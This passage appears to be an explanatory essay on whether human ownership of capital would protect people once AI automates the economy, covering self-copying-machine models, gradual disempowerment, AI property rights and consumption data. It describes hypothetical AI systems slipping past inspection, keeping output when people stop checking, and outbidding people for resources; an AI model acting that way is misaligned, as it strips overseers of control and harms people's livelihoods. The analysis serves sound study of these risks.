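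Ownership also depends on political power, because shares are worthless unless courts enforce the owner's rights. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that reduce their profits, and highly capable software would find more. Alexander concludes that regulating companies that use such software would amount to the unsolved technical problem of giving AI the right goals. However, he doesn't predict this kind of economy, because he expects superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build such an economy.

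### Machines that copy themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show that people could lose out even if they owned everything. In their model, machines run on a fixed supply of electricity, and each machine's software divides the machine's output between new machines and consumer goods. Every new machine receives a copy of the software that built it. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine.

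Suppose machines last one year and their total yearly output is 20 times the square root of their number. People can consume whatever is left after the machines replace themselves.

| Machines | Total output | Replacement machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 160 | 64 | 96 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. With 400, output is twice as high but all of it goes into replacing machines.

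Which of these outcomes lasts depends on how well buyers can tell machines apart. Suppose a copying error produces a machine that builds 1.01 copies of itself instead of one. If buyers can read its software, the price of such machines can fall to zero. Firms then have no reason to supply the electricity for extra copies, and the error doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the difference, the number of faulty machines grows by 1 per cent a generation until they dominate. Machines that make still more copies can then displace them, until nothing is left for people.

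Ely and Szentes prove that, in their model, accurate but imperfect inspection does not prevent this. Suppose inspectors count a machine's copies with an error of up to 10 per cent either way, with larger errors steadily rarer. They scrap the copies whenever the count is higher than a normal machine could receive. A machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies fails inspection one time in eight, so its line dies out. One that makes 1 per cent too many fails only one time in 200, so its line still grows by half a per cent a generation. With more accurate inspection, only smaller deviations would survive, but they would still spread.

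The result is less general than it looks, because the proof assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limit. If every error up to 10 per cent were equally likely, a machine that made 1 per cent too many copies would fail one time in 20, and its lineage would shrink.

The model also has no engineers who could correct the software. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich criticise Dan Hendrycks's related argument that natural selection will give AI systems a drive for survival and dominance. They point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Companies now train and test each new model deliberately, so there is little blind copying for selection to act on. This protection against selection would weaken if AI designed its own successors and people could no longer check the results.

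Most troublingly, people in the model still own all the firms and all the electricity when their consumption reaches zero, but by then this property has no value. Ownership therefore protects people only if what they own keeps producing things they can use.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case that doesn't depend on copying errors. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has good reason to educate them and give them a say, but it would have less reason if it lived on taxes from AI profits. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to companies that don't, and the winners could use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Each loss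 of human influence would make the next more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever while they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. The first could lead to the second, because people with little influence would find it hard to stop the process.

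The main criticism, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that somebody will still own the machines even if people stop earning wages. If AI systems receive no pay, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they are paid, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. The essay therefore predicts that wealth and power will become concentrated among a few people. Its guess is that the disempowerment of everyone, even with AI's technical alignment problems solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

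In that case production would still serve people, but very few of them. A person with no capital or political influence might fare little better in an economy run for a few hundred owners than in one run for nobody.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence include feedback that worsens the loss but none that restrains it. People respond to what they expect, so a society that saw its influence shrinking might resist long before it was gone. English labourers, for example, rioted over threshing machines. But resistance can fail, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs workers. The objection gives a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict.

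### Living on capital

The essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humanity with Europe's landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland. Industrialists often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so landowners could not easily buy a share in every promising business. Index funds have a similar weakness, because they hold large established companies and miss most start-ups.

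According to the essay, AI agents will build up capital in much the same way. An owner who can't predict how much an agent will earn can't charge it the full value of the capital it uses. The agent keeps the difference and invests it.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, as one reader replied, the nobility's heirs are still rich on average, so the precedent is a loss of relative power, not poverty. Second, industrialists could keep their profits because the law let them own property. A tractor does not keep part of the harvest, and an AI agent could keep part of what it produces only if people gave it property or stopped checking what it did with theirs.

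Some people want to give AI systems property rights. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that people could then live entirely on income from capital, and that AI systems would respect human property because seizing it might disrupt capital markets in general. This would protect people only while AI systems needed those markets and could not take human property without alarming other owners.

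People who live on capital alone also lose a safeguard, because they cannot fall back on wages if their savings disappear. Many households own very little capital to begin with. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, suggests giving a small part of the extra output to people whose work has lost its value. In one scenario, full automation raises growth to 18 per cent a year, enough to increase output tenfold in 14 years. If workers had earned 60 per cent of the original output, 6 per cent of the new output would replace all their wages. Korinek warns, however, that such redistribution could be politically difficult.

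### What people may still want from people

Some jobs might also survive full automation. Korinek gives eight reasons why demand for human work could last, and considers four of them temporary. Machines take time to build and install. Some skills, such as restoring antique clocks, depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Many clients will trust a human doctor or lawyer more, even one who only passes on an AI system's advice. The law requires judges, politicians and company officers to be human, though legislators could change it.

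The other four reasons have more to do with human nature. Parents may want a person to look after their children, and patients may want a therapist who has known emotional pain. Football and ballet impress audiences partly because the performers have human bodies. Many religions require a person to carry out their rites. Finally, people may have to judge whether AI systems are doing what people want.

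Korinek expects even some of this demand to decline, because a parent who insists on a human carer may have to give up more and more quality as machines improve. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more optimistic, arguing that richer people care more about relationships, status and exclusivity, which bring human workers back into production. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* gives an extreme example from the art market. A supposed Picasso sold for $2 million, and although it was a perfect visual copy, its owner was unhappy to learn in 2008 that it was a forgery.

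Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on sailing boats and horses. In some growth models, spending on an old product stays constant while its share of a growing economy falls to zero. Spending on human services could do the same, though economic theory can't predict how much people would earn by providing them.

Services provided by people can spread income from machines only if someone already has a claim to that income. If a singer and a childminder hire only each other, neither gets any money to buy food from an automated farm. Somebody who owns machines or receives a public payment has to hire one of them first. Human jobs therefore help people without capital share in the output, provided that other people still own the machines and want to spend.

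### What households have received so far

So far, automation has not turned production away from households. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at a fairly stable 70 per cent or so of national output. The official accounts show more variation over a longer period. (Government purchases and net trade make up the rest of output.)

| Year | Household consumption | Private investment |
|---|---|---|
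| 1929 | 74% | 16% |
| 1950 | 64% | 19% |
| 1980 | 61% | 19% |
| 2000 | 66% | 20% |
| 2024 | 68% | 18% |

Tractors, assembly lines, computers and the internet all spread during this period, yet investment stayed between 16 and 20 per cent of output in the years shown. Household consumption fell below half of output only during the Second World War, when the government was buying weapons. In Britain, historians' estimates suggest that investment roughly doubled during early industrialisation, from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to about 12 per cent in the early 1830s. Most output still went to consumption.

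US household consumption rose from 66 to 68 per cent of output between 2000 and 2024, while labour's share of income fell by several percentage points. Households also spend income from capital, pensions and public benefits, and the consumption figure includes medical care that public insurance pays for. A falling labour share therefore need not reduce consumption, at least over the range seen so far. However, the total doesn't show how consumption is distributed, and it could stay high while a few rich households accounted for more of it.

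The AI building boom has affected growth much more than the shares of output going to investment and consumption. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. In an economy of about $30 trillion, each extra $300 billion a year spent on data centres raises the investment share by one percentage point. The boom would have to add over $600 billion a year, without displacing other investment, to lift that share from 18 per cent to above its 2000 level of 20 per cent. Even then, consumption need not fall as a share of output, because many of the chips and servers are imported, and the national accounts count them as investment but subtract imports when calculating output.

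### Why heavy investment may still serve people

A high investment share could be a sign that production was ceasing to serve people, but it could also be the share that lets people consume the most. In the table of self-copying machines, people consume the most when half of all output goes into replacing machines. The best share depends on how much machines add to production. In Ely and Szentes's model, it equals the elasticity of output with respect to machines, which is 0.5 in the example. If the elasticity were 0.9, people would consume the most when 90 per cent of output went into replacing machines.

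Consumption's share of output also does not measure how much people consume. If the share fell from 68 to 10 per cent while output rose twentyfold, people would consume nearly three times as much. In China, a milder case, households consume only about 40 per cent of national output and slightly more goes to investment, yet living standards have risen greatly since the 1990s.

People may also invest heavily for a time to consume more later. Suppose the owners of a fully automated economy earn 20 per cent a year on their wealth, and they cut their spending from 70 per cent of their income to 10 per cent and reinvest the rest. Their wealth and consumption then both grow by 18 per cent a year. Their consumption at first falls to a seventh of its old level, but it recovers after about 12 years and is almost four times its old level after 20. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that, under standard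 assumptions about saving, consumption grows explosively if fully automated machines keep improving.

All of this assumes that the owners decide how much to reinvest and can change their minds. The investment share can't show whether they have that choice. A fund that reinvests 90 per cent of its income because its owners want to retire rich looks the same in the national accounts as one that will never pay them anything. The difference would appear when the owners tried to withdraw and spend their money.
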